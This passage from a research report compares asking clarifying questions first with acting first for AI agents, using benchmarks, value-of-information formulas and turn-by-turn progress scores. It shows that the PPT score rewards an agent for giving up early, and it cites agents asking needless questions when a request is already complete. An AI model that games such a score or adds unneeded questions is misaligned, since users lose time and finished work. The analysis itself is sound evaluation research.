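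Searching early may do less harm than answering early. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 questions into clues and had ten models answer them using document search. The system searched at every turn, using all the clues the user had given so far. Scores were on average 11.7% lower than when the models got the whole question at once. The loss was 16.3% when each search used only the newest message, and 17% when the models had no search. These figures somewhat understate the losses because the paper scores each conversation by its best answer, even if a worse one followed.

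Acting first depends on the agent handling corrections well. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) studies users who change their request partway through, which to the agent looks much like a user rejecting its assumption. Accuracy fell by up to roughly 30%, and DeepSeek V3.2's drop on database queries was among the largest. On programming tasks, GPT-5.1 easily used up its limit of 100 tool calls.

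These losses may not last. Small open models had lost at least 31% in sharded conversations, and the training method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75% to 100% of that loss. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models keep their ability but misjudge what the user means, and reports that a method based on this diagnosis greatly reduced the loss. If developers adopt such methods, there will be less reason to avoid either the extra turns that come with asking first or the late corrections that come with acting first.

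For coding agents, extra turns have so far raised the cost without consistently changing the success rate. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) reports an October 2026 pilot at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. The researchers split the descriptions of 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into three messages each. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.7 Flash each attempted every task three times with the whole description and three times with the split one. Splitting the description roughly doubled the cost. The success rate rose for some models and fell for others, mostly by no more than it varied from run to run. The researchers ran no significance tests, so a small effect on success is still possible.

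The doubled cost came from building in three stages from partial requirements, which is what supporters of asking first want to avoid. Each message gave the agent something to build before the next one arrived, and because the messages were fixed in advance, asking a question would have gained it nothing. An agent that asked two questions and then built everything once might have cost far less, but the pilot didn't test this. Still, the agents usually did as well in the end as those that had the whole description from the start, so starting early did little visible harm for a user who cares about the finished code and not the bill.

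### Users who always answer

Most of the evidence for asking first comes from simulated users who are always available, never tire of questions and have the answer ready. Laban and colleagues call their simulation idealized because every conversation supplies enough information to finish the task and the user never goes off topic. They expect models to do worse with real people.

They inspected 200 of their simulated conversations and found errors in fewer than 5%, and errors that put the model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2%. Barres and colleagues found a much higher error rate in their airline tests. But the check shows only that the simulated user followed its instructions, not whether a person would have known the answer or bothered to reply.

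Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) come closer to measuring what users can answer. They removed information from real software issues and had a model write all its questions before a separate coding agent started work. They counted a question as answerable if the complete issue contained the requested fact and the shortened one didn't. A user can respond to "Share the stack trace" by copying an error report from the screen, but "What is the middleware execution order?" is about the program's internals, which the person reporting a fault has probably never seen.

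The table covers 250 issues, all attempted by the same coding agent, and only the source of the questions varies. CLARITI is a small model that Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig trained to ask fewer and better questions. GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per issue, but only about 37% of them were answerable. The other three or so could not have produced new information, either because the complete issue didn't contain the answer or because the shortened version already did.

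| Who wrote the questions | Questions per issue | Answerable | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | – | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 34% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 37% | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 37% | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full issue | 0 | – | 41.6% |

Most of the questions would have wasted a person's time, which supports part of the case for acting first. Even so, asking GPT-5's list of questions before any coding raised the success rate by 13 points. As the number of questions grew, the success rate levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell.

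Vijayvargiya and colleagues go further and argue that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless material. When they trained CLARITI without a reward for answerable questions, it resolved only 24.4% of issues. But the share of its questions that were answerable fell only from 37% to 34%. GPT-5 nano had about the same share, and its questions led to 29.6% of issues being resolved, so something else probably contributed to CLARITI's drop.

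The 37% is also a rough proxy for what people know. The written issue may leave out things its author could easily have looked up, such as a version number, or include details another user would not know. GPT-5 judged which questions were answerable and played the user who answered them, with no person involved in either step.

The burden of an interruption is harder to measure. The simulated users in these studies lose no time when an agent questions them. Pu and colleagues got an agent to ask less by telling it the user was busy, but nobody was actually busy. Timing probably matters a lot. Someone who has just sent a request is likely to be looking at the screen, so an opening question may take her a few seconds to answer. Twenty minutes later she may be in a meeting, and the agent could wait an hour for a one-word answer. This favours asking at the start rather than in the middle, provided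 the agent can identify at the start what it needs.

### What happens with deployed agents

Anthropic has published some of the best data on agents working with real people. It used Claude to sort 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, its coding agent, by why the agent stopped, and 500,000 interruptions by why the person stepped in. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, so they describe older models, and some of Claude's labels may be wrong.

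Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 12% to request passwords or access, and 11% to get approval. Only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. An agent usually has to look at the code before it can offer sensible alternatives, so the high share of stops to offer a choice fits the idea of acting first and then asking about something concrete. However, the categories don't separate opening questions from later ones.

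As people gain experience with an agent, they seem to supervise it less closely but interrupt it more often. New users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and this share rises to over 40% by their 750th session. Over the same period, the share of turns they interrupt rises from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from checking every step to watching and correcting, which is how acting first is supposed to work. The change may also reflect harder tasks, or the product's default settings, which make new users approve each action.

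None of this shows that the agent's questions were worth asking. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks.

The case for acting first is stronger when turns are short. The median turn in Claude Code takes about 45 seconds, and a user can reject a wrong attempt of that length almost as quickly as she could have answered a question. But in January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and a mistaken assumption at the start of one of those wastes far more time.

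Many users also never send a second message. Slinko and colleagues examined 4,782 sessions of software engineers using JetBrains products and found that 50.9% contained a single user message, while 33% contained at least three. In the single-message sessions, an opening question would have required the user to write another message. Some of those users presumably got what they wanted and others may have given up, but message counts don't show which.

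### What a reversible step can still cost

Those who prefer to ask first reply that undoing a step doesn't recover the work that went into it and doesn't always remove its effects. In the sharded conversations, answers got longer with each new attempt because models added to earlier versions instead of replacing them. Laban and colleagues found that even the correct programs averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 for correct programs written from the full instruction, which leaves more code to maintain.

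Irreversible actions are rare, though perhaps not as rare as they first appear. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on Claude, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This makes a strong case for letting agents get on with most steps. But a task can involve many calls. If each call in a 50-call task independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one would be

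1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 33%.

In reality, such calls will cluster in certain jobs, so most tasks will contain none and some will contain several. The average is therefore a poor guide for an agent that answers customers' emails.

The other danger is that nobody notices the assumption. The most common reason people interrupted Claude Code, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. That figure includes only cases in which someone was watching and knew enough to object, so it leaves out the wrong assumptions that users missed. Users who approve everything automatically have fewer chances to catch them.

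Stating the assumption helps only if the user sees it. In its advice on writing style, OpenAI warns that apps hide an agent's progress updates once the final answer appears, so the answer has to make sense without them. An agent might say in an update that it assumed the traveller wanted the lowest fare, but leave this out of the final itinerary. She would see an evening arrival at a good price and not know that the agent had passed over a morning flight.

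## The case for deciding request by request

A fixed rule to ask first or act first fails in predictable cases. An agent that always asks will bother a traveller about which card to charge when she has only one on file, and an agent that always acts may spend $140 of her money on a ticket she can't use. Supporters of selective asking want the agent to decide request by request, and to ask only when it expects the answer to help the user more than the question inconveniences her.

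The idea is much older than language models. In 1966 the decision theorist Ronald Howard considered how much a construction company should pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid for a contract. His answer was the company's expected profit if it knows that bid, minus its expected profit if it doesn't. If the company would make the same bid either way, the information is worth nothing. By the late 1990s Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research was leading work on LookOut, a scheduling assistant that decided when to start a dialogue with the user. LookOut is the main example in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*.

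### When a question pays for itself

Suppose one fact is missing. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's best guess is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, *q* the cost of a question, and *r* the chance that the user's answer settles the matter. An agent that acts on its guess has an expected loss of

(1 − p)L.

An agent that asks pays *q* for certain. With probability *r* the answer settles the matter and nothing more goes wrong. Otherwise the agent falls back on its guess, so the expected total is

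q + (1 − r)(1 − p)L.

Asking is the cheaper choice when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

r(1 − p)L > q.

The left side is the loss the question is expected to prevent. Suppose the agent is 70% sure the traveller wants the cheapest flight, her answer would settle the matter 80% of the time, and asking uses one unit of her patience. Losses are measured in the same unit.

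| | Correctable mistake (L = 2) | Non-refundable booking (L = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss the question prevents | 0.48 | 4.8 |
| Expected cost of acting | 0.6 | 6 |
| Expected cost of asking | 1.12 | 2.2 |
| Better choice | Act | Ask |

The agent is equally unsure in both columns, so a rule such as "ask when less than 80% confident" would treat the two bookings the same way. With these values of *r* and *q*, the agent needs to be about 94% sure to make the non-refundable booking without asking, but only 38% sure to make the correctable one.

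*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) analyzes a similar choice for a robot that has failed at something and can either try the repair it thinks is right or ask a person one question. When asking a question carries a penalty of 3, a robot whose diagnosis is right 40% of the time incurs an average total penalty of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks. At 80% accuracy, the averages are 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking. Acting becomes the better choice above 59% accuracy. This threshold falls to 24% if the penalty for a question is 6, and at a penalty of 10 the robot should never ask. The threshold applies to the robot's own accuracy, so a robot that is bad at diagnosis should ask even about a fault that a better one could identify.

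The rule leaves out permission. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that an answer has no positive information value if it leaves the agent's beliefs, its authority and the value of its later actions unchanged. The answer to "Shall I book it?" may tell the agent nothing new about what the traveller wants, but a yes gives the agent permission to book. Under the airline policy in τ²-Bench, the agent needs the traveller's consent even when *p* is 1 and the formula gives a question no value.

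*L* is harder to estimate when the user can correct mistakes. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats actions, like questions, as a source of information, because the user may respond to a wrong result by saying what is wrong with it. If the user notices a correctable mistake, *L* is roughly the effort of the correction and the second attempt. Suppose *L* is 2 if the traveller catches the mistake in time and 20 if she doesn't. Using the numbers above, the agent should ask instead of acting once the chance that she misses it exceeds about 12%.

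### Adding a look-up

Often the agent can also search for the missing fact. Let a read-only look-up cost *s* and find the fact with probability *k*. If it fails, the agent still has the choice between asking and guessing, so the expected cost of looking first is

s + (1 − k) × (the cheaper of asking and acting).

Take *s* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.5. For the non-refundable booking, looking first gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.3, which is better than the 2.2 for asking straight away. For the correctable mistake, it gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, slightly better than the 0.6 for guessing. The agent should therefore search before asking or guessing in both cases, even when the stakes are high. If it finds nothing, it should ask before making the non-refundable booking and guess when the mistake is correctable.

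A quick search is worth trying even if it will probably fail. In the non-refundable case, searching is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 9%. If only the traveller knows the fact, as with the $500 limit in the sample airline task, *k* is zero and the search is wasted. The calculation also depends on the agent being able to tell whether it found the right fact, which isn't guaranteed when several past bookings are on file.

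*ToolGate* (2026) applies this test to agents that work with images, and has them make a tool call only if the expected gain outweighs the drawbacks. It also points out that the gain can't be measured from a single run, because nobody sees how that run would have gone without the call.

### Getting the numbers from a language model

To use the rule, an agent needs probabilities. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, get them by prompting the model to assign a probability to each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, the model predicts how likely each answer is, then re-estimates the probabilities of what the user wants as if it had received that answer. The agent uses these estimates to calculate how much better its best action would be, on average, after asking. If the improvement from the best question exceeds the penalty per question, the agent asks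 it and repeats the calculation with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

Dong and colleagues set the stakes and question costs themselves. In a version of the game 20 Questions, correctly identifying an animal earned 1 point and correctly diagnosing a patient's disease earned 10. They compared the rule with agents that never ask, ask a fixed number of questions, or ask until their confidence passes a threshold. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the combined game.

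| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The comparison favored the alternatives, since Dong and colleagues tried nine settings and kept the best for each cost, while the rule needed no tuning. They say the largest gain, 1.36 points, came at high costs, but it came at the middle cost, and the rule lost at the two highest. At a cost of 0.20, the best alternative was never to ask. The rule is meant to stop asking when the cost is high, but its negative score there means it kept asking questions whose answers weren't worth the cost.

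Across the full set of tests, which also covered flight recommendations and online shopping, the rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The tests compared the same model under different rules for when to stop asking. They support adapting the number of questions to the task, but they didn't vary whether the agent asked before or after its first tool call.

### SAGE-Agent

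Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty Guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, instead take the probabilities from each tool's documentation, which lists the arguments the tool needs and often the values each argument can take. Their system, SAGE-Agent, uses this information to work out how far the agent is from a complete tool call.

Suppose a booking tool needs a cabin (economy or business) and a departure time (morning, afternoon or evening), and the traveller has mentioned neither. SAGE-Agent gives a known argument a certainty of 1 and an unknown argument with *n* possible values a certainty of 1/*n*. An open-ended argument, such as a free-text note, gets a tiny fixed value. It multiplies these together, so its certainty about any one complete booking is

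1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

SAGE-Agent would make the call if its certainty were above a set level. At 1/6 it isn't, so a language model writes candidate questions, each aimed at particular arguments. An answer about the departure time would raise the certainty to 1/2, a gain of 1/3, while an answer about the cabin would raise it only to 1/3, a gain of 1/6. SAGE-Agent therefore asks about the time, rules out the values that conflict with the answer, and recalculates. It stops asking when the best remaining gain is small compared with its current certainty, or when it reaches a limit on questions. If a tool call fails, it can ask about the error.

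The system also subtracts 0.5 for each time it has already asked about an argument. In the example, this would cancel the gain from asking about the departure time again.

SAGE-Agent differs from the ask-or-act rule in two important ways. It counts every wrong call as equally bad, so it would treat the refundable and non-refundable tickets the same. It also treats the possible values as equally likely, even if the traveller has flown economy on her last 30 trips. In effect, it can estimate *p* and choose between questions, but it has no real *L* and almost no *q*.

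Suri and colleagues tested it on ClarifyBench, which they built for the purpose. It has 92 tools for documents, vehicles, share trading, travel and files. To make ambiguous requests, they hid up to three arguments of a successful tool call, had GPT-4o write five versions of the request without them, and had a person pick the best. The other two types of request are complete ones and ones that are impossible to carry out. They report 716 tasks in total, but the counts for the three types add up to 652. A simulated user answers questions and makes follow-up requests.

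The main measure is coverage, the share of tool calls with the correct arguments. All the methods in this comparison use GPT-4o and can ask questions.

| Method | Coverage, ambiguous requests | Questions | Coverage, complete requests | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent with a question tool | 42.9% | 2.68 | 61.2% | 2.15 |
| Prompted to anticipate ambiguity | 54.3% | 2.07 | 67.0% | 2.14 |
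| Compares many possible solutions | 45.6% | 3.42 | 67.0% | 2.94 |
| Basic agent given the tool details | 55.7% | 2.56 | 68.1% | 2.10 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 71.7% | 1.08 |

Suri and colleagues summarize this as 7–39% more coverage on ambiguous tasks with 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. Those percentages are relative. In absolute terms, SAGE-Agent led the basic agent by 17 points and the best alternative, which simply put the tool details in the prompt, by 4. The 2.7-fold reduction in questions was on complete requests, and the largest reduction on ambiguous ones was about 2.5-fold. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, the lead over the best alternative shrank to 2 points.

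The reduction in questions is the more convincing result. SAGE-Agent asked roughly half as many questions as the agent with the tool details and did at least as well. But when a request already contained everything the agent needed, it still asked roughly one question per task, which would give users reason to be annoyed.

Suri and colleagues also used the certainty score to train small models to choose between calling a tool, asking, declining and answering directly. The training rewards a correct tool call more when certainty is high and a question more when it is low. Accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 36.7% to 62.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run may have gained less.

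### Rewarding questions that reveal the goal

An agent can also learn from experience which questions help. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, presented at ICML, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to watch another agent work and decide when to question the user. This model, which they call a clarifier, steps in after a tool call has returned a result, so its questions belong to an act-first strategy as this report uses the term.

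The training reward measures how much an exchange helps the clarifier predict what the user really wants. Let *G* be the text of the true goal, *N* its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), *x* the conversation so far, *Q* the question and *A* the answer. The reward is

R = [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)] / N.

The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal more probable and negative if it makes the goal less probable. Staying silent gets a reward of zero, so a useless question does no better than silence and a distracting one does worse. After 200 training steps the average reward was about 0.15, so an exchange raised the probability of each token of the goal by a typical factor of e^0.15, or 1.16. The simulated user in training revealed information only in response to specific questions. If it had also done so for vague questions, the clarifier could have been rewarded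 for asking them.

They trained the clarifier on retail tasks from τ-Bench, the forerunner of τ²-Bench, then compared each agent with and without it on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Across five agents, they report that average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with only 0.3 more steps per task. But their figures for the individual agents with the clarifier average 27.0%, which makes the gain 3.4 points, not 3.7. That average gives equal weight to the retail gain of 1.4 points and the airline gain of 5.4. Counting every task equally would lower the overall gain to about 2.6 points.

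Much of the benefit didn't require the special training. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the success rate was 15.4% without a clarifier, 17.8% with the trained one, and 18.1% when an untrained DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the questions. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, the trained clarifier reached 39.7% and an untrained Qwen3-8B clarifier reached 39.6%. In that last pairing, though, the trained clarifier asked far fewer questions, about 0.7 per task compared with 2.7, which saved the user time that the success rate doesn't measure.

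The formula can also reward questions that don't improve the agent's decision, a weakness it shares with other measures of information. Suppose the only two suitable flights are on the same airline and arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal part of her goal and could earn a reward, but it wouldn't help the agent choose between the flights.

### Measuring what a question changes

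That flight example comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026). *CLEAT* measures a question by its effect on the result. During training, the researchers stop the agent partway through a task and run it forward several times from the same point with the same hidden user goal. In some runs the agent first asks about a chosen fact, such as the budget. In the others it continues freely and may still ask questions of its own. The value of the question is the average score of the first group minus that of the second. If the agent succeeds in three of four runs in the first group and two of four in the second, the value is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

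This addresses the problem that one run can't show what a step was worth. It also accounts for what the agent does with the answer. Classical value of information assumes a perfect decision maker, who is never worse off for learning a free fact. A real agent may ignore or misuse the fact, so the measured value can be zero or negative.

CLEAT trains a small controller to predict these values and uses the same runs to train the agent itself. After training, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it if that value is above zero. Otherwise the agent carries on without asking. The agent improves during training and may no longer need a question that once helped, so the controller gets fresh data throughout. Freezing the controller early lowered scores by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings where the researchers tried it.

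The main experiments all start from Qwen3-4B, another small model, and compare CLEAT with other prompting and training methods. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Method | UserGym Travel | τ²-Bench airline | τ²-Bench retail | τ²-Bench telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with no changes | 26.7% | 23.8% | 20.9% | 20.0% |
| Value-of-information threshold | 49.2% | 31.7% | 27.5% | 21.2% |
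| Information-gain reward | 43.8% | 25.0% | 18.0% | 22.1% |
| Strongest alternative | 50.5% | 33.3% | 30.0% | 24.2% |
| CLEAT | 63.7% | 35.0% | 32.5% | 24.9% |

CLEAT had the highest average in all ten settings. Its lead over the next-best method was 13 points on UserGym Travel, which tests how well an agent finds out a traveller's preferences, but only 0.8 to 2.5 points on the three τ²-Bench domains, where the agent has to do much more with its tools. Scores in those domains varied by about 1 to 3 points between three repeated runs, so the lead in any one of them could be luck.

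When Huang, Zhang and colleagues used an information-gain score to choose which questions to explore in training, airline and telecom results were 3.3 and 2.0 points lower than with no guidance. Guidance by measured value did better than both in all six settings they tried. They suggest that informative questions may use up turns the agent needs for the task. This agrees with Howard's point that a fact is valuable only if it changes a decision.

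CLEAT is limited in practice because its controller chooses from a fixed menu of things to ask about and its training depends on replaying the same conversation with the same user many times. This requires simulated users, since real ones won't tolerate the repetition.

### How good are the inputs?

The ask-or-act rule is only as reliable as its four inputs, and agents seem to be bad at estimating one of them, *p*. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had GPT-5.1 and four other models state their confidence at each step of shopping, household and web tasks. Stated confidence was systematically higher than the actual success rate, for GPT-5.1 by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points depending on the task and the prompt. These results measure confidence in completing the task, which differs from *p* because an agent can guess the user's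 wishes correctly and still fail a hard task. Even so, gaps this large give little reason to trust an agent's estimate of *p*.

Overconfidence does the most damage when the stakes are moderate. Suppose the agent estimates a 95% chance that its guess about the non-refundable ticket is right, when the true figure is 70%. The rule then gives 0.8 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so the agent books. Its expected loss is 6, compared with 2.2 if it had asked. If the loss from a wrong guess were 200, the rule would give 8 and the agent would ask despite its overconfidence. If the loss were 2, it should act at either level of confidence.

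Adjusting the threshold for asking doesn't fix this for all models. Matsnev also had the models rate how incomplete a request was from 0 to 1, and ask a clarifying question if the rating passed a threshold. Their decisions were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and unnecessary questions. On household tasks, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 cut GPT-5.1's F1 from 0.74 to 0.07 but raised DeepSeek-V3.2-exp's from 0.71 to 0.88. A developer would have to retune the threshold for each new model. Asking for the ratings may also distract the agent, as average task success fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, though a difference that small could be chance.

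A little evidence on *r* comes from the study of software issues by Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, in which only about 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable. If *r* were 0.37 instead of 0.8, the loss needed to justify a question in the flight example would rise from about 4 to 9, but the agent should still ask about the non-refundable ticket.

Researchers usually make up the values of *L* and *q*. Dong and colleagues set the value of a diagnosis at ten times that of an animal and apply the same penalty to every question, and they acknowledge that this simplifies the real burden on a person. The tenth interruption of the afternoon is probably more of a burden than the first. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids part of the problem by using tasks for which a solver can calculate the best plan. In its benchmark, Ask2Decide, an operator knows facts that are missing from the records,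 and the solver computes exactly how much each fact could change the best decision, which gives each answer an objective value. This works because the tasks are optimization problems with a defined score, which a request like "sort out my Philadelphia trip" lacks.

It is also unclear how much these methods add to a good current model. SAGE-Agent's results come from GPT-4o, CLEAT's come from models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the information-gain clarifier did no better than a larger untrained one. A prompt may achieve some of the same effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a third fewer questions when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was very busy, which in effect raises *q*. OpenAI's sample instructions for GPT-6.2 make an exception for irreversible actions, which in effect raises *L* for those actions. None of these experiments compares a value-of-information method with a late-2026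 model given such instructions.

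## How scores of turn-by-turn progress treat the two strategies

Most of the scores so far depend only on how a task ends, so an agent that books the right flight in two turns scores no higher than one that takes seven. But whether an agent asks or acts first mainly affects what happens before the end. At ICLR 2026, Chong and colleagues from SAP and Stanford University introduced two scores that measure an agent's progress after every turn.

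One of these scores, AUC, tends to favour agents that start with tool calls. This may not show that acting first works better, since the leading agent in Chong and colleagues' example earned most of its credit with a search that found nothing.

### How the scores work

In the Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose (TED) framework, GPT-4.1 simulates a user with a fixed goal in one of two styles. The expert user gives complete and precise information. The non-expert user is casual and vague, always leaves something out, and shares only what the agent asks about.

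The agents attempted 21 airline tasks and 25 retail tasks from τ²-Bench, with 20 attempts at each task and a limit of 15 turns. They also attempted 37 phone-assistant tasks from ToolSandbox, with eight attempts at each and a limit of eight turns. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, mistral-nemo and mistral-large, all from 2025 or earlier.

Each task has a list of subgoals in plain English, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". GPT-4.1 also acts as the judge. It reads the conversation and the tool calls up to a given turn and decides which subgoals the agent has achieved. Progress after turn *t* is

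p(t) = subgoals achieved by turn t / all subgoals in the task.

AUC is the area under the curve of progress against turns. The paper writes it as the integral of p(t) from 0 to the maximum number of turns. In practice, SAP's *Source code for agent_inspect.metrics.scorer.auc* joins the progress values with straight lines, takes the area from turn 1 to the last turn *N*, and divides by *N* − 1 so that the score can't exceed 1:

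AUC = [p(1)/2 + p(2) + … + p(N − 1) + p(N)/2] / (N − 1).

If a conversation ends early, the final progress value fills the remaining turns up to the limit.

PPT, or progress per turn, is simpler. If *T* is the first turn at which progress reaches its final value, then

PPT = p(T) / T.

Suppose the traveller's task has three subgoals: search for flights, tell her what is available, and book the morning flight. With an eight-turn limit, the two strategies score as follows.

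| | Progress after turn 1 | After turn 2 | After turn 3 | AUC | PPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, then ask which flight she prefers | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Ask what matters to her, then search | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.33 |

The ask-first agent scores zero on its first turn because the subgoals are all tool calls or facts to tell the user. The traveller's answer counts only when it leads to one of those. Adding a subgoal such as "Agent should ask about the arrival time" would reward the question even when the agent didn't need to ask it.

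### The reminder task

In one ToolSandbox task, a non-expert user wants to know what a reminder says. The agent has four subgoals:

- get the current time
- search for upcoming reminders
- do that search after getting the time
- tell the user that the reminder says "Buy a nice rich navy bathing dress"

Three of the four are about making tool calls, and the third adds nothing if the agent has done the first two in the right order.

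Mistral-nemo called tools in its first turn, while GPT-5 began with questions. Both had a PPT of 0.20, which is 1/5, so both finished in turn 5. But mistral-nemo's AUC was 0.88 and GPT-5's was 0.61. These curves fit the scores:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turns 5–8 | Area | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-nemo | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 6.125 | 6.125/7 = 0.875 |
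| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 4.25 | 4.25/7 = 0.607 |

The curves are reconstructed from the reported scores, using the area under each curve from turn 1 to turn 8, divided by 7. With four equal subgoals, no other curve fits mistral-nemo's scores. Two other curves fit GPT-5's scores, but both also show zero progress after the first turn.

The gap depends on the turn limit. Under the 15-turn limit of the airline tasks, the same two conversations would score 0.94 and 0.80, which halves the gap. Under a five-turn limit, they would score 0.78 and 0.31. An AUC from ToolSandbox therefore isn't comparable with one from the airline tasks.

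The dialogues make mistral-nemo's lead look much less impressive. Chong and colleagues print three exchanges from each conversation. Mistral-nemo searched for reminders set for today, found none, and suggested that the reminder might be for yesterday or tomorrow. The user told it to try tomorrow. That search also found nothing, and the user then suggested looking at any future date, which worked.

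Mistral-nemo had 75% of the credit after its first turn, when it had told the user only that there was no reminder. It could have widened the search itself after the first failure, since searching more dates doesn't alter any data. Instead, a user who was supposed to be clueless had to work out how to find the reminder.

GPT-5 did no better. It first asked for the user's time zone and whether to look for all of today's reminders or only the next one. It then asked for an identifier for the user's reminders profile. The user couldn't remember the email address, but GPT-5 found the reminder without it, so that question was unnecessary. The time zone question probably was too, because the agent had a tool for getting the current time. Asking which reminders the user wanted was more reasonable, though a search might have turned up only one.

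The simulated user also made a mistake by telling GPT-5 that the reminder was "about buying something", despite instructions not to reveal what the reminder said.

Neither transcript is a fair example of its strategy. A good agent would have checked the time, searched all upcoming reminders and reported the result in its first turn, scoring 1 on both AUC and PPT.

The whole gap in AUC comes from the credit for tool calls. If the only subgoal were to tell the user what the reminder says, both agents would have had zero progress until turn 5 and full progress from then on, so each would have scored 3.5/7 = 0.50.

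### What one opening question costs

Suppose a question delays everything the agent does by one turn and changes nothing else. PPT for a completed task then falls from 1/*T* to 1/(*T* + 1). If the agent still finishes within the limit, AUC falls by

[1 − p(1)/2] / (N − 1),

where p(1) is the progress it would have made in its first turn without the question.

For a task the agent could finish in one turn, an opening question cuts PPT from 1 to 0.5, while AUC falls only from 1 to 0.93 with an eight-turn limit, or to 0.96 with a 15-turn limit. For a task that takes five turns, PPT falls from 0.20 to 0.17, while AUC with an eight-turn limit falls by between 0.07 and 0.14, at least if the agent would otherwise have made steady progress. An opening question therefore lowers PPT most on short tasks, but can lower AUC more on long ones.

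PPT can penalize a one-turn delay far more than AUC does, which complicates Chong and colleagues' suggestion to use AUC when early progress matters and PPT when it doesn't. On one airline task with an expert user, mistral-nemo finished in the first turn and GPT-4o mini in the second. Their AUCs were 1 and 0.982, but their PPTs were 1 and 0.5.

A more serious problem with PPT is that an agent can raise its score by giving up. SAP's *Source code for agent_inspect.metrics.scorer.ppt* divides the highest progress by the number of the first turn that reached it, whether or not the agent finished the task. If mistral-nemo had stopped after its first failed search for the reminder, its PPT would have been 0.75/1 = 0.75. It continued until it found the answer and got 0.20.

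Something similar seems to have happened on the same airline task with a non-expert user. Mistral-nemo had a higher PPT than GPT-4o mini (0.25 versus 0.125) but a lower AUC (0.482 versus 0.714). These scores are consistent with mistral-nemo achieving half the subgoals by turn 2 and no more after that, and GPT-4o mini achieving all of them in turn 8. If so, PPT ranked mistral-nemo higher even though only GPT-4o mini completed the task.

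It may also affect the averages. On the easier airline tasks with non-expert users, mistral-nemo had a higher PPT than GPT-4o mini (0.48 against 0.37), although it completed fewer of the tasks at least once (60% against 80%). PPT scores are fairly comparable only between runs that got equally far.

### Averages for mistral-nemo and GPT-5

Outside the reminder task, mistral-nemo leads GPT-5 in only one of four settings, so its lead on that task may not reflect a general advantage of acting first. In the table, the first number in each pair is mistral-nemo's and the second is GPT-5's. The airline rows cover all 21 tasks, easy and hard.

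| Tasks and user | Average progress | AUC | PPT | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, non-expert | 0.71 / 0.78 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.92 / 0.84 |
| ToolSandbox, expert | 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.84 / 0.95 |
| Airline, non-expert | 0.36 / 0.77 | 0.56 / 0.77 | 0.25 / 0.30 | 0.38 / 0.91 |
| Airline, expert | 0.67 / 0.80 | 0.87 / 0.89 | 0.44 / 0.47 | 0.86 / 0.91 |

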